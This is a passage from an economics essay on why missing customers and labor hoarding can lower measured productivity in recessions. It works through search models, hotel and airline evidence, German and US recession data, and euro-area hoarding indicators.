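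The bias goes the other way when one firm takes customers from another. Suppose two tour companies each have ten guides and sales of $1,000 a day, with empty seats on every tour. One uses AI to aim its advertising better and wins $50 a day of business from the other. Its revenue per worker rises by 5 percent and its rival's falls by 5 percent, so comparing the two gives an effect of 10 percent. The adopter's 5 percent gain is real, and if prices stayed the same, its guides also serve more tourists, but the two companies together serve no more than before. Adding up such estimates across firms would credit AI with growth that didn't happen.

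The executives' survey is vulnerable to this, since reaching customers was one of the two motives most closely linked to gains. We can't tell whether the extra sales of firms that invested in AI came from their competitors by comparing them with firms that didn't invest. Baslandze and colleagues calculate that implied gains in 2025 were 1.0 percentage point higher at the firms that invested. But the executives had already been asked to isolate AI's effect, so the difference mostly confirms that executives at firms without AI investment attribute less to AI.

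Comparing whole markets instead of firms would avoid much of the problem. If tour companies in some cities adopt AI earlier than those in others, a researcher can compare total tourists served per guide across cities. Business that moves between rivals in the same city then cancels out. But the researcher would still miss a change in demand that reaches every city, even if AI caused it, for instance through layoffs that reduce consumer spending and lower prices everywhere.

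## Services that exist only when a customer arrives

A tour bus company can't store empty seats and sell them later. A manufacturer short of orders can add goods to its inventories, where they count as output, but the empty seats on a half-full bus never appear in GDP, even though the company has paid for the driver, the fuel and the whole bus. Bai, Ríos-Rull and Storesletten (2024) note that only a ride someone buys adds value in the national accounts. Their paper, *Demand Shocks as Technology Shocks*, sets out a theory of how customers affect productivity.

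A restaurant's measured productivity also falls when fewer customers come. Suppose a restaurant serves 100 diners on a normal evening, with staff who together work 50 hours. Each diner pays $30 for a meal with $10 of ingredients, so each meal adds $20 of value. Output is $2,000, or $40 per hour worked. A month later, only 70 diners come. The same staff work the same hours with the same skill and effort, and are ready to serve 100. Menu prices haven't changed. Output is now $1,400, or $28 an hour, a fall of 30 percent, because the staff spend less of their time serving diners.

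Measured productivity falls more if the cook has already bought fresh fish for 100 customers and throws away what is left. The restaurant then takes in $2,100 and uses up $1,000 of ingredients, so it adds $1,100 of value, or $22 an hour. This is a drop of 45 percent.

The true loss may be a little smaller than these figures, because 70 diners in a room for 100 get quicker service and a better choice of tables. Bai and colleagues make the same point about booms: when every table is taken, customers have to compromise more on what they get, so some of the restaurant's apparent productivity gain comes from customers accepting less.

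### Customers' effort as an input

In standard models, output depends on labor and capital, and prices adjust until firms sell everything they can make. Bai and colleagues add the effort that customers put into finding sellers. Bai and colleagues published the theory in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2026, after circulating versions of it for more than a decade. Its simplest version has these parts:

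- *z* is what each seller can supply if a customer comes. It stands for true productivity.
- *D* is the total effort that households put into searching for sellers.
- *T* is the number of sellers, which the researchers set to 1 for convenience.
- *M(D, T)* is the matching function, which gives the number of sellers who find a customer.
- *Ψ* is M / T, the share of sellers who find a customer, and so the share of capacity in use.

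Measured TFP is then true productivity multiplied by the share of capacity in use:

measured TFP = z × Ψ(D), where Ψ(D) = μ × D^φ

Here μ is search efficiency, and φ is the percentage by which matches rise when search effort rises by 1 percent. Bai and colleagues set φ to 0.32. φ is below 1 because extra customers partly get in each other's way, for example by heading for the same tables.

Suppose restaurants in a city can serve 10,000 meals an evening and normally sell 81 percent of them, the share that Bai and colleagues use for the whole economy. If people put 10 percent less effort into going out, the share falls to 0.81 × 0.9^0.32, or 78.3 percent, and the restaurants sell 7,830 meals instead of 8,100. Measured TFP falls by 3.3 percent, although z hasn't changed. Search effort would have to drop by about two thirds for measured TFP to fall by 30 percent, as in the single restaurant above.

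Measured TFP changes in this model because statisticians count the waiters' hours but not the time customers spend finding a table. If they counted search effort as an input, measured TFP would equal z.

Customers in this model can choose between cheap restaurants that are hard to get into and expensive ones with free tables, and firms set their prices accordingly. In the resulting equilibrium, filling another table would take customers more effort than the meal is worth to them, so the empty tables are not a sign of waste. In the usual picture of a recession, by contrast, people would like to work and buy more but can't.

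Bai and colleagues use "demand shock" to mean a change in how much households dislike searching, which they admit involves "some abuse of terminology". This is different from losing a job or worrying about the future. They also consider a more familiar demand shock, in which households become less patient and want to spend more now. In the simple version of their model, these households consume more and save less, but search effort, hours, output and measured TFP stay the same. The theory therefore shows that customers' behavior can change measured productivity while technology stays the same, but not that every fall in spending will do so.

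### How much of the business cycle comes from search

To estimate the size of the effect, Bai and colleagues build a larger model with capital and investment. Its shocks are changes in how much people dislike searching, how much they dislike working, technology generally, and the technology for making investment goods. They use Bayesian estimation, which starts from rough assumptions about the size and persistence of each shock and revises them to fit the data. The main version uses data on US output, investment and labor productivity, and on the time people spend shopping.

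Technology shocks and search shocks have the same effects on output, hours, consumption and saving, so data on shopping time are needed to tell them apart. In the simple version of the model, with the researchers' parameter values, search effort rises by only about 0.2 percent when better technology raises output by 1.3 percent, because there is a little more to find. If output rises by the same amount because people mind shopping less, search effort rises by about 3.3 percent. A boom with a lot of extra shopping therefore looks like the result of a search shock rather than better technology.

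Bai and colleagues also estimate the model without shopping data, using the price of investment goods instead. They then separate the two shocks by assuming that technology improvements are permanent and that search shocks fade. Households save more of a temporary gain than of a permanent one, so their saving helps show which shock occurred.

The table shows how much of the variance, or fluctuation, in output and total factor productivity (TFP) comes from search shocks in different versions of the model.

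| Version of the model | Share of output variance | Share of TFP variance |
|---|---|---|
| Main version, with shopping data, 2003–2019 | 39% | 39% |
| Main version, without shopping data, 1967–2019 | 66% | 58% |
| Customers search only for consumption goods, with shopping data | 28% | 23% |
| Owners can vary how intensively they use capital, with shopping data | 45% | 37% |
| Firms can store goods, with shopping data | 37% | 44% |
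| Firms can store goods, without shopping data | 63% | 60% |

Bai and colleagues put their main results at 39 to 60 percent. The upper end depends on an assumption about which shocks last, and without shopping data the "search shock" can include anything else that affects how buyers and sellers meet. The lower figures are therefore more informative, and they fall to about a quarter if firms don't have to search for the machines they buy.

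The value of φ is also uncertain, because nobody has directly measured how much sales rise when customers search harder. Bai and colleagues infer φ from differences in what households pay for identical products and from how much more time richer households spend shopping. When they estimated it from national data instead, they got values between 0.09 and 0.44. With those values, a 10 percent fall in search effort would lower measured TFP by 0.9 to 4.5 percent.

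They also checked whether more familiar demand shocks could explain the data. With shopping data, replacing the search shock with a change in patience made the fit much worse. This result partly follows from the design of their main model, in which a change in patience can't move shopping separately from hours of work. Without shopping data, the patience version fitted better than the main search version, although a search model with different household preferences did better than both. The case for search over ordinary demand shocks therefore depends a good deal on whether shopping time is a good measure of search.

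### Whether shopping time is a fair measure of demand

Bai and colleagues measure shopping time with the American Time Use Survey, adding up the time that people aged 25 to 59 spend shopping for goods, using professional and personal care services, arranging household services, and traveling for these purposes. The total averages a little over five hours a week. After they remove long-run trends, its correlation is 0.56 with GDP and 0.52 with the TFP residual, where 1 would mean that the two always move together.

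These correlations come from 17 annual observations that include only one deep recession. Even if each year were independent of the last, a measured correlation of 0.56 would be consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

Other work with the same survey supports the idea that people shop less in a slump. Petrosky-Nadeau, Wasmer and Zeng (2016), in *Shopping time*, found that average shopping time was lower in 2008–2010 than before the recession. In an earlier version, Wasmer and Zeng (2014) reported that the unemployed cut back most. Before the recession they had spent more time searching for goods than people with jobs, and during it they spent less. This is surprising because the unemployed have more free time.

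However, people who buy less also spend less time in line and at the checkout. Petrosky-Nadeau and colleagues' measure of shopping time includes buying as well as searching, as does the one in Bai and colleagues' model. Shopping time could therefore fall as a result of a recession instead of helping to cause it. The main estimate allows for little of this, because it attributes 89 percent of the variance of shopping time to search shocks. If households lose income because technology has got worse, and then make fewer trips to the shops, the estimate will probably attribute much of the fall in productivity to search. If they make fewer trips because they are worried about their jobs, it will again attribute the fall to search, but it will at least be correct that customers stayed away.

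People also shop around to save money, and they may do more of this in a recession. According to NBER's *Food Shopping Behavior During the Great Recession*, a summary of research on about 325 million household purchases, families shopped more intensively during the recession even though it saved them less. Doubling the number of shopping trips lowered the price a household paid by 12 percent before the recession and by about 9 percent during it. A family that visits three supermarkets to find cheaper milk spends more time searching but doesn't buy any more milk.

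Duras notes in a study of time use that economists still disagree about whether shopping time rises or falls in recessions. The findings don't necessarily conflict, because time spent hunting for food bargains and total shopping time can move in opposite directions. But an hour of shopping doesn't always reflect the same amount of demand. The measure also probably leaves out time spent at restaurants, which is neither shopping nor personal care. It seems reasonable to use shopping time as a rough sign of whether customers are becoming more or less active, but not to treat the 39 percent as a direct estimate of how weak spending affects productivity.

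### Services and goods that can be stored

Bai and colleagues say that value added counts only when someone buys the product. That is true of a haircut, but a chair counts when the workshop makes it, even if nobody has bought it. Their main model treats the whole economy like a restaurant, in that any output customers don't find is lost.

An extension of the model addresses this by separating goods from services. Unsold services still disappear, but unsold goods go into inventories and can be sold later. Goods in inventory lose 19 percent of their value a year, which reflects the cost of storage. Output includes the change in inventories. Services make up 87 percent of the value added in consumption and 52 percent of that in investment, in line with US data.

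As the table shows, search shocks matter about as much for total output and TFP as they did before. With shopping data, they account for 48 percent of the variance in services but only 2 percent of the variance in consumption goods. Even when Bai and colleagues assume that customers find goods without searching, search for services alone accounts for a third of the variance in output and 40 percent of the variance in TFP. The extension therefore fixes the accounting problem without changing the main result, mostly because storable goods are a small part of the economy. However, while the predicted ratio of inventories to sales rises in recessions, as the actual ratio does, it swings more widely.

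### Idle time when prices don't adjust

A restaurant with 30 empty places could try to fill them by cutting its prices. The central question in Michaillat and Saez's *Aggregate demand, idle time, and unemployment* (2015) is whether weak demand leads to idle staff or cheaper meals. Like Bai and colleagues, they assume that customers have to find sellers, but they let demand fall for ordinary reasons, such as people wanting to spend less.

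In the simplest version, households sell services to each other. Together they can supply *k* services, and as customers they make *v* visits to sellers. The ratio x = v / k is the tightness of the market, which is high when there are many customers for each seller. Output is:

output = f(x) × k, where f(x) = (1 + x^−γ)^(−1/γ)

Sellers use a share f(x) of their capacity and are idle for the remaining 1 − f(x) of the time. The parameter γ determines how easily customers and sellers find each other. When γ is 1, f(x) equals x / (1 + x). Suppose a town's hairdressers can do 100 haircuts a day and tightness x is 4. They do 80 haircuts and are idle 20 percent of the time. If customers make half as many visits, tightness falls to 2. The hairdressers then do 67 haircuts and are idle a third of the time, so their output per hour at work falls by 17 percent.

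This happens if the price of a haircut is fixed. If prices are competitive, they fall until tightness is back at 4. The hairdressers again do 80 haircuts a day, at a lower price, and measured productivity doesn't change as long as the deflator reflects that price. Michaillat and Saez show that partly rigid prices have similar effects to fixed prices. In the full model, idle employees are also less profitable, so firms want fewer employees and unemployment rises.

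Michaillat and Saez test the two cases with US data. They estimate tightness from a Census Bureau survey in which factories report how much of their capacity they use. Tightness fluctuates a lot, which fits fixed prices better than competitive ones. It also tends to rise and fall with output. In their model this points to changes in demand, because better technology would raise output but lower tightness by increasing capacity relative to the number of customers.

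Bai and colleagues object that the way this test is built favors demand. In the model that Michaillat and Saez use, only a demand shock can move tightness and output in the same direction. In Bai and colleagues' own model, better technology also makes it worth searching harder, so tightness and output rise together after either kind of shock, and their correlation can't be used to identify which one occurred. In both models, missing customers can leave staff idle and lower measured productivity. The models differ on how to recognize this in the data and on whether prices have to be rigid for it to happen. The test also relies on a survey of factories, which leaves out services, where the effect should be strongest.

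### Customer search compared with worker effort and machine use

Standard utilization adjustments focus on how hard employees work and how long machines run, not on customers' search. Bai and colleagues tested capital use by adding the Federal Reserve's figures for manufacturing capacity utilization. Shocks to the cost of using capital explained less than 0.1 percent of the variance of output and TFP. Machine use could still matter, because search shocks explained 79 percent of the variance of capacity utilization in the same estimate. In the model, owners run their machines less when customers stay away.

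Gantert (2022), in *The Impact of Active Aggregate Demand on Utilisation-adjusted TFP*, made a fuller comparison using a model in which prices adjust slowly. Different versions of the model include customer search, worker effort and capital use, separately or together. Gantert estimated each version on nine US data series from 1985 to 2019, including output, hours, inflation and capacity utilization. The versions can be ranked by log data density, which is higher when a version makes the actual data more probable. A difference of 5 counts as very strong evidence for the version with the higher density.

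| What can change utilization | Log data density |
|---|---|
| Capital use | 4,801 |
| Capital use and worker effort | 4,811 |
| Worker effort | 4,814 |
| Customer search, worker effort and capital use | 4,829 |
| Customer search, simplest version | 4,839 |
| Customer search, with inventories and lasting customer relationships | 4,845 |

Customer search alone fits better than the usual combination of effort and capital use, and adding those two to it makes the fit worse. Gantert nevertheless prefers the version with all three, because ruling out any change in effort or machine use would go against most earlier research. This seems sensible, since density rankings compare whole models, including all their other assumptions, and a version can rank lower because of its complexity even if everything in it is real.

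The data on services are a greater weakness. The United States has no long survey of capacity utilization in services, so Gantert had to approximate it from US industrial data and the size of the swings in European service surveys. The comparison therefore favors customer search without any direct evidence of how busy American restaurants, hotels or hairdressers were. The ranking held up when Gantert left out the capacity data, which helps somewhat but can't replace a direct measure of unused capacity in services.

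In Gantert's full model, changes in utilization of all kinds make up about 47 percent of the fluctuations in TFP, compared with 50 percent in the San Francisco Fed's utilization-adjusted series. The timing of these changes matches much less closely. The two estimates of utilization had a correlation of 0.66 after 1995 and zero before, when the capacity survey used a different method.

### Evidence from hotels and airlines

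Most services don't record how much of their capacity customers use, but hotels and airlines do. Butters (2020), in *Demand Volatility, Adjustment Costs, and Productivity*, used these records to study what happens when demand rises and falls over the year. Neither industry can store what it sells, but airlines, unlike hotels, can move their capacity to another city in the low season.

Suppose two hotels each sell an average of 80 rooms a night. One sells 80 every night and has 80 rooms. The other sells 100 in summer and 60 in winter, so it needs 100 rooms. Its managers and staff are just as good, but it sells only 80 percent of its available room nights over the year, while the first sells them all. Annual data would show the same sales and more capital, and the second hotel would look less productive. Butters expresses this as:

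measured productivity = true productivity × capacity utilization

Butters had monthly data for hotels in 92 US metropolitan areas from 2006 to 2009, divided into segments such as economy and luxury. The data also covered five airlines' flights to airports in the same areas from 2003 to 2013. For both hotels and airlines, Butters calculated how much the number of customers varied from month to month relative to its average. Hotels might cause some of this variation themselves, for instance by closing rooms for repairs in winter. To reduce this problem, Butters relied on the variation in the whole metropolitan area, which one group of hotels can hardly affect.

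Demand was about equally volatile for hotels and airlines. An increase in volatility of one standard deviation, a typical difference between hotel markets, lowered hotel occupancy by about 2 percent but had no detectable effect on the share of airline seats filled. Airlines avoided the loss by changing their schedules. When the number of passengers to a destination rose by 1 percent, the number of flights rose by 0.73 percent. When hotels sold 1 percent more room nights, the number of rooms available rose by only 0.07 percent.

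The effect on TFP depends on which other inputs a hotel can adjust. If it can send staff home and buy fewer supplies in winter, only its rooms stand idle, and they account for about 20 percent of its costs. If it has to keep its staff as well, 55 percent of its costs are fixed. The table shows the result of applying Butters's formula to the second hotel above, and an estimate of how much of the variation in productivity across the hotel markets comes from volatile demand.

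| Inputs that the hotel can't adjust | Measured TFP of the seasonal hotel, compared with the steady one | Share of variation in hotel productivity due to volatile demand |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms | −4% | 1% |
| Rooms and staff | −12% | 8% |
| All inputs | −20% | 26% |

A more cautious method, based on the regression results, gives shares of 1, 4 and 9 percent. Most differences in productivity between hotel markets therefore have other causes, but a low season can make a capable hotel look inefficient.

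Butters studied predictable changes within a year, not recessions. The results support the basic mechanism in a setting where there is little doubt that customers are the cause, since a beach resort's staff don't become less capable in January. The results don't show how far productivity falls in a national slump, when the effect could well be larger. An airline can move planes from Boston to Miami in winter, but this doesn't help if passengers are staying home everywhere, and neither airlines nor hotels can plan for a recession as they plan for the seasons.

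## Whether employers keep or cut hours

A quiet hotel loses less measured productivity if it can send staff home, and an economy in a slump loses less if employers cut hours. As in the chair workshop, measured productivity falls if hours fall by less than output and rises if they fall by more. For example, a print shop's staff work 800 hours a week and produce 8,000 booklets, or 10 an hour. Orders then drop by 10 percent, so the owner prints only 7,200.

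| What the owner does | Hours | Booklets per hour | Change in output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends overtime but keeps everyone | 768 (−4%) | 9.4 | −6% |
| Cuts hours in step with orders | 720 (−10%) | 10.0 | 0% |
| Lays off staff and cuts hours further than orders | 680 (−15%) | 10.6 | +6% |

In the last row, the remaining staff have to print more per hour than before. Output per hour rose in this way across US businesses as a whole in the recession of 2007–2009, although that sounds unlikely when business is bad. German employers' response matched the first row.

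Economists have changed their minds about whether productivity normally rises or falls in a slump. *The Genealogy of the Labor Hoarding Concept* (Biddle 2014) recounts that in the early 20th century they expected output per hour to rise. Wesley Mitchell, a leading American student of business cycles, gave three reasons in 1913: employers dismiss their least efficient workers first, the others are less tired because they work little overtime, and fear for their jobs makes them work faster. Better data later suggested the opposite. Thor Hultgren's 1960 study of individual US industries covered 99 contractions and 90 expansions of production. Hours per unit of output rose in 70 of the contractions, meaning that productivity fell, and declined in 83 of the expansions. By the mid-1960s the usual explanation was labor hoarding, in which firms keep more workers than current output needs because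 firing and rehiring are costly.

### Why employers keep staff they don't currently need

Walter Oi published the best-known account of these costs in 1962. Suppose the print shop spends $5,000 to hire and train a press technician, or about $100 a week over the year she is likely to stay. Her wage is $1,000 a week, so the owner will hire her only if he expects her work to bring in at least $1,100 a week. Oi called the extra $100 the "periodic rent" and its ratio to the wage, here 10 percent, the "degree of fixity."

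Once she has started, the owner can't recover the $5,000, so he compares only her wage with what her work brings in. If weak demand lowers what she brings in by 8 percent, to $1,012, the owner keeps her because that is still more than her wage. A packer who earns $600 and needed almost no training might bring in only $606 in normal times. After the same 8 percent drop, the packer brings in $558, which is less than his wage, and the owner lets him go.

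Biddle points out that Oi wasn't trying to explain productivity. Oi's model needs a further assumption to do so. His firm sells in a competitive market, where weak demand lowers the price. The technician then prints as many booklets as before, and real output per hour doesn't change if the deflator reflects the lower price. Her output per hour falls only if the shop also sells fewer booklets, for instance because the owner doesn't cut his price or because a small cut wins few new orders.

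The owner's decision also depends on how long he expects the slump to last. If he lays the technician off and orders recover, he has to spend another $5,000 on a replacement. If her work now brings in only $700 a week, keeping her costs him $300 a week. He still saves money by keeping her if orders recover within about 16 weeks. Employers in the euro area seem to reason this way. *Holding on* (Bodnár, Botelho and colleagues, 2025) found that among firms whose business had worsened, those that kept their staff were less pessimistic about sales in the next quarter than those that cut jobs. In 1963 the economist Arthur Okun listed other reasons to keep staff, including severance pay, contracts and the morale of the remaining workers.

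Some jobs are necessary at any level of output. Suppose the manager, the bookkeeper and the cleaner work 200 of the print shop's 800 hours, and the other 600 go into printing. When orders fall by 10 percent, the owner can cut printing to 540 hours, but he still needs the other 200. Total hours fall by only 7.5 percent, to 740, so output per hour drops by 2.7 percent. The effect on measured productivity is similar to that of hoarding, though this isn't strictly hoarding because nobody is idle. It may also last longer than the effect of hoarding, since the owner can eventually let an idle printer go but will need a bookkeeper for as long as the shop is open.

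### How many hours firms hoard

In the early 1980s Jon Fay and James Medoff asked managers of US manufacturing plants about the quarter in which their plant's output had reached its most recent low. Fair (1984), in *Excess Labor and the Business Cycle*, describes a draft of their study that covered 168 plants. The typical plant had paid for about 8 percent more blue-collar hours than it needed for regular production. Some of these hours went into other useful work, which left about 5 percent that the plant was hoarding. Fernald and Wang (2016), in *Why Has the Cyclicality of Productivity Changed?*, summarize the version published in 1985, in which half of the extra hours went into tasks such as maintenance, cleaning and training, so the idle part was about 4 percent.

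The 8 percent figure matters more for measured productivity than the 4 or 5 percent. When a machinist repaints the factory or trains a colleague, she does useful work, but her hours are counted and the plant's recorded output doesn't rise. If a plant uses 8 percent more blue-collar hours than its output requires, its output per blue-collar hour is about 7 percent lower than it could be.

These figures depend on managers' estimates, sometimes made more than a year later, of how many hours they had needed. Fair therefore compared them with an estimate from national data. He assumed that firms had no spare labor when output per paid hour was at a peak, drew straight lines between the peaks, and attributed any shortfall below these lines to excess hours. On this measure, US businesses had 4.5 percent more hours than they needed in late 1980 and 5.5 percent more in early 1982. Fair considers these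 estimates consistent with the survey, because a single plant's worst quarter is usually worse than the economy's, and manufacturing has deeper slumps than other industries.

The agreement is encouraging, but Fair's method can't distinguish idle labor from a real slowdown in efficiency, which would also put output per hour below the line. This matters especially for 1980–1982, because he had to extend the line from the 1973 and 1977 peaks.

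Fair also used his model to simulate how quickly employers cut excess hours. In one simulation, output falls by 8 percent within two quarters and stays there. Excess hours rise by 4.1 percent by the second quarter, but only half of that increase remains by the fourth. If output takes four quarters to fall by 8 percent, excess hours rise by at most 3.1 percent. Labor hoarding therefore lowers output per hour most early in a sudden slump. After that, measured productivity can recover while demand is still weak, because employers are cutting the excess hours they had kept.

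### Germany in 2008 and 2009

Germany's economy shrank more than the US economy in the global recession of 2008–2009, but German employers cut far fewer hours. *What Explains the German Labor Market Miracle in the Great Recession?* (Burda and Hunt, 2011) breaks down the fall in output in both countries. The figures are in log points, which are close to percentages for changes of this size.

| Change from peak to trough of GDP | Germany, early 2008 to early 2009 | United States, late 2007 to mid-2009 |
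|---|---|---|
| Output | −6.8 | −4.2 |
| Total hours worked | −2.9 | −6.7 |
| Hours per worker | −3.3 | −2.1 |
| Output per hour | −4.0 | +2.5 |

Germany is a fairly clear case of lost demand. It had no housing bubble, and its output fell because world trade collapsed and foreign customers stopped ordering. Nothing obvious would have made its workers less capable within a year.

German employers mostly responded by shortening working time, which limited the fall in output per hour to 4 log points, compared with about 7 for output per worker. The fall in output per hour shows that firms also kept people at work for more hours than production required.

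Burda and Hunt give several reasons why so few Germans lost their jobs. Employers had little confidence in the preceding boom and had hired less than usual, which accounts for about 40 percent of the expected job losses that didn't happen. Slow wage growth may account for another 20 percent. The spread of working time accounts, which let employees work extra hours in busy periods and take the time off later, probably also helped. Suppose a machinist has 60 extra hours in her account when orders collapse. Her employer has to pay for those hours at the overtime rate if it lays her off, but it pays no premium if it sends her home early on full pay until the account is empty. By then, a recovery may be close enough that a layoff no longer makes sense. Burda and Hunt couldn't measure this effect directly, and they leave about 40 percent of the missing job losses unexplained.

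German firms hired cautiously before the recession. If this left them short of staff in 2007, their output per hour may have been unusually high, and part of the later drop may have been a return to normal.

German employers don't always respond in this way either. Output per hour rose strongly in Germany's four previous recessions. In the recession that began in 1973, for example, GDP fell by 2.4 percent from peak to trough and employment fell by 4.3 percent.

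### Layoffs that raise the average

Layoffs can raise output per hour even if nobody works differently. Suppose a clothing firm has ten experienced tailors who each sew 12 shirts a day and ten beginners who each sew 8, so the average is 10. Orders fall from 200 shirts a day to 168, and the firm lays off four beginners. The other 16 tailors can sew 168 shirts a day, or 10.5 each. Measured productivity rises by 5 percent while output falls by 16 percent.

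This often happens, because less skilled workers lose their jobs first. Fernald and Wang give this change in the workforce as one reason US labor productivity held up better than TFP in 2007–2009, since their TFP measure adjusts for workers' education and experience. Even that measure misses differences between people of the same age and education, which managers can often see when choosing whom to dismiss.

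Average productivity also rises if the least productive firms close, or if demand falls most in industries with low output per hour. Suppose restaurant workers produce $30 of value per hour, bank workers produce $90, and each group works 50 hours. The average is $60. If restaurants lose 40 percent of their sales and cut hours to match, the average rises to $67.50, although output per hour hasn't changed in either industry.

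US output per hour rose during the pandemic in 2020 even though output collapsed, as restaurants, hotels and shops cut a large share of their hours while many better-paid office jobs continued from home. This isn't a clean example of weak demand, because governments ordered many of these businesses to close.

Finally, a smaller workforce has more and better equipment per person. A print shop that runs only six of its ten presses will keep the six fastest. The standard textbook prediction is therefore that productivity rises when employers cut labor, and this seems to fit parts of the Great Depression. *Labor productivity during the Great Depression* (Bordo and Evans, 1995) reports that output per unit of labor moved in the opposite direction to output in several US manufacturing industries between 1929 and 1933. Bordo and Evans conclude that labor hoarding doesn't easily explain that slump,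 even though the fall in demand was enormous. But Biddle notes that the Bureau of Labor Statistics' productivity indexes began to fall when the Depression started.

### Harder work by those who remain

Mitchell's claim that people work faster when they fear for their jobs is hard to test with national data, because layoffs also change who is working. *Making Do With Less* (Lazear, Shaw and Stanton, 2014) avoids this problem by using records from a large US services company whose computers tracked each employee. The records include about 5.6 million daily observations of 23,580 employees doing the same task at sites in many states between June 2006 and May 2010.

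Their theory is that workers choose how hard to work by weighing the strain against the risk of dismissal:

expected benefit = G(e) × (W − c(e)/k) + (1 − G(e)) × (1 − u) × R

Here *e* is effort and G(e) is the probability that it is enough to keep the job. *W* is the wage, and c(e)/k is the worker's cost of effort, which is lower for people with more ability *k*. A worker who loses the job stays unemployed with probability *u*, and otherwise finds another job worth *R*. When unemployment rises, losing the job becomes more costly, so workers have more reason to work harder.

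Productivity at the company rose by 5.4 percent during the recession. Lazear and colleagues found that it rose by 4.8 percent among the 1,623 people who worked there throughout. They also estimated that the departure of slower workers added about 1 percent to average productivity and the arrival of better recruits added about 0.45 percent. Together, these changes in staff explain at most 27 percent of the gain, and the rest came from people working faster.

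The differences between sites are stronger evidence that the job market caused the rise in productivity. When unemployment in a state rose by 5 percentage points more than elsewhere, productivity at the company's sites there rose by about 4 percent more. This comparison removes the effects of company-wide changes in a given month, such as new software.

However, the company's computers recorded the time employees spent handling transactions but not the time they spent waiting for them, so the study can't show whether the company hoarded labor. If employees work 5.4 percent faster but the share of their shift spent on transactions falls from 95 to 88 percent, for example, output per hour at work falls by 2.4 percent. Waiting time was short at this company, which sent people home when there were too few customers. At other companies, waiting time may matter more than effort. Fernald and Wang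 cite a time-use study by Burda, Genadek and Hamermesh, which found some evidence that people loaf less at work when unemployment is high, but also that labor hoarding outweighs this effect.

Working faster is a change in effort, so it falls outside the question of whether weak demand can lower measured productivity when skill and effort stay the same. But it can offset the loss from idle time in the statistics. If output per hour doesn't change in a slump, some workers may be waiting for orders while others work faster than usual.

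### The changed pattern in the United States

Since about the mid-1980s, US output per hour has no longer reliably fallen in recessions. *The Vanishing Procyclicality of Labour Productivity* (Galí and van Rens, 2020) compared two periods after removing long-run trends and very short-lived movements from the data.

| Correlation of US output per hour with | 1948–1984 | 1985–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.63 | 0.07 |
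| Hours worked | 0.23 | −0.43 |

Employers' decisions about hours explain much of this arithmetically. The typical swing in hours was 80 percent as large as the swing in output in the earlier period and 110 percent as large in the later one. The average employer thus moved from the first row of the print shop table toward the last.

The negative correlation between hours and output per hour is uncertain, partly because errors in the data push it down. If statisticians overestimate hours in one quarter, they also underestimate output per hour. Other economists have found that the correlation stays positive if employment figures come from a survey of households instead of employers. Fernald and Wang attribute one such result to comparing the output of businesses with employment in the whole civilian economy, including government. When they use household data for hours and match the coverage,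 the correlation still declines. Galí and van Rens take no firm position on whether productivity has become countercyclical, meaning that it rises in recessions. A safer conclusion is that we can no longer infer much about the direction of output per hour from a fall in US output.

TFP changed less. It went from strongly to weakly procyclical, and in the 2007–2009 recession it fell sharply and then rebounded. Fernald and Wang attribute most of the change since the 1980s to smaller swings in utilization, for which they discuss several possible reasons.

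**Easier hiring and firing.** This is the explanation that Galí and van Rens favor. In their model, output depends on employment *n*, effort *e* and technology *a*, all in logarithms:

output = (1 − α) × (n + ψe) + a

output per worker = −αn + (1 − α)ψe + a

Their values are one third for α, which reflects diminishing returns to labor, and 0.3 for ψ, the weight on effort. "Effort" here covers anything that lets firms get more or less from the same staff. If output has to fall by 4 percent and hiring is expensive, a firm might cut employment by 3 percent and let effort fall by 10 percent, which lowers output per worker by about 1 percent. If hiring is cheap, the firm might cut employment by 6 percent and leave effort unchanged. Output per worker then rises by about 2 percent, even though demand has fallen by as much as in the first case.

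Galí and van Rens argue that hiring became cheaper because workers changed jobs less often, which left firms with fewer people to replace. In their model, each additional hire costs more than the last. When they put the actual decline in turnover into the model, hiring costs fall from 3 to 1 percent of output, and the correlation between output and output per worker falls from 0.75 to 0.61. In the data, the correlation fell from 0.78 to 0.50, so the model reproduces about half of the change. They also use workplace injuries as a rough measure of effort, since people who rush tend to have more accidents. The injury rate fluctuated less after the mid-1990s, as the theory predicts.

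Fernald and Wang report that, in industry data, employment became less variable relative to hours per worker. This doesn't fit this explanation well, because easier hiring and firing should have made employment relatively more variable. Galí and van Rens reply that changing working hours is also costly, so hours per worker are a poor measure of the adjustments firms make when they can't easily hire or fire.

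Utilization varies more in factories, especially those that make durable goods, so the economy's average varies less as it shifts from manufacturing to services. But this shift was too gradual to explain a sharp change in the 1980s, and the pattern also changed within industries. Wang's *Vanishing Procyclicality of Productivity?* attributes most of the decline in the cyclicality of TFP to service industries. This is somewhat surprising, because a restaurant's measured productivity falls quickly when it has no customers. The result may be partly due to how these estimates infer utilization from hours per worker, which don't change if waiters work their normal shifts with fewer customers.

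Fernald and Wang report that changes in demand have become a smaller cause of economic fluctuations relative to changes in technology. In their data, better technology raises productivity but lowers hours at first, because firms can meet existing demand with less work. If technology causes more of the fluctuations, productivity and hours will more often move in opposite directions, even if employers respond to a loss of customers as they always did. Galí and van Rens object that the pattern has also changed when researchers examine responses to one type of shock at a time.

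If employers have become quicker to cut staff, a future fall in demand may leave US output per hour unchanged or even raise it. If demand shocks have simply become rarer, a large one could still lower output per hour, as such shocks did before the 1980s. The recession of 2007–2009 favors the first explanation, because output per hour rose despite a severe fall in household demand. But that is only one recession, and TFP fell in it. A future US slump therefore seems more likely to lower measured TFP than output per hour. If output per hour does fall, it will probably fall early in the slump.

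Evidence from other countries is mixed. Fernald and Wang cite one study which found that the cyclicality of productivity changed in the same direction in the typical advanced economy as in the United States. Another found a much weaker change outside the United States, and a third found that productivity in the European Union had become more procyclical.

### Labor hoarding in the euro area since 2022

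The European Central Bank (ECB) measures labor hoarding as the share of all surveyed firms that report worse business conditions but haven't reduced their workforce. If 25 percent of firms report worse conditions and 68 percent of those haven't reduced their workforce, the indicator is 17 percent. Bodnár and colleagues report that the indicator averaged 13 percent before the pandemic, peaked at almost 30 percent in the third quarter of 2022 during the energy crisis, and fell to 17 percent by the third quarter of 2025.

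The 17 percent is a share of firms, not workers, and the indicator counts a firm regardless of how many spare workers it has. It includes firms whose conditions worsened because energy became expensive rather than because they lost customers. It also counts a firm as hoarding if it keeps its staff but shortens their hours, in which case output per hour may not fall.

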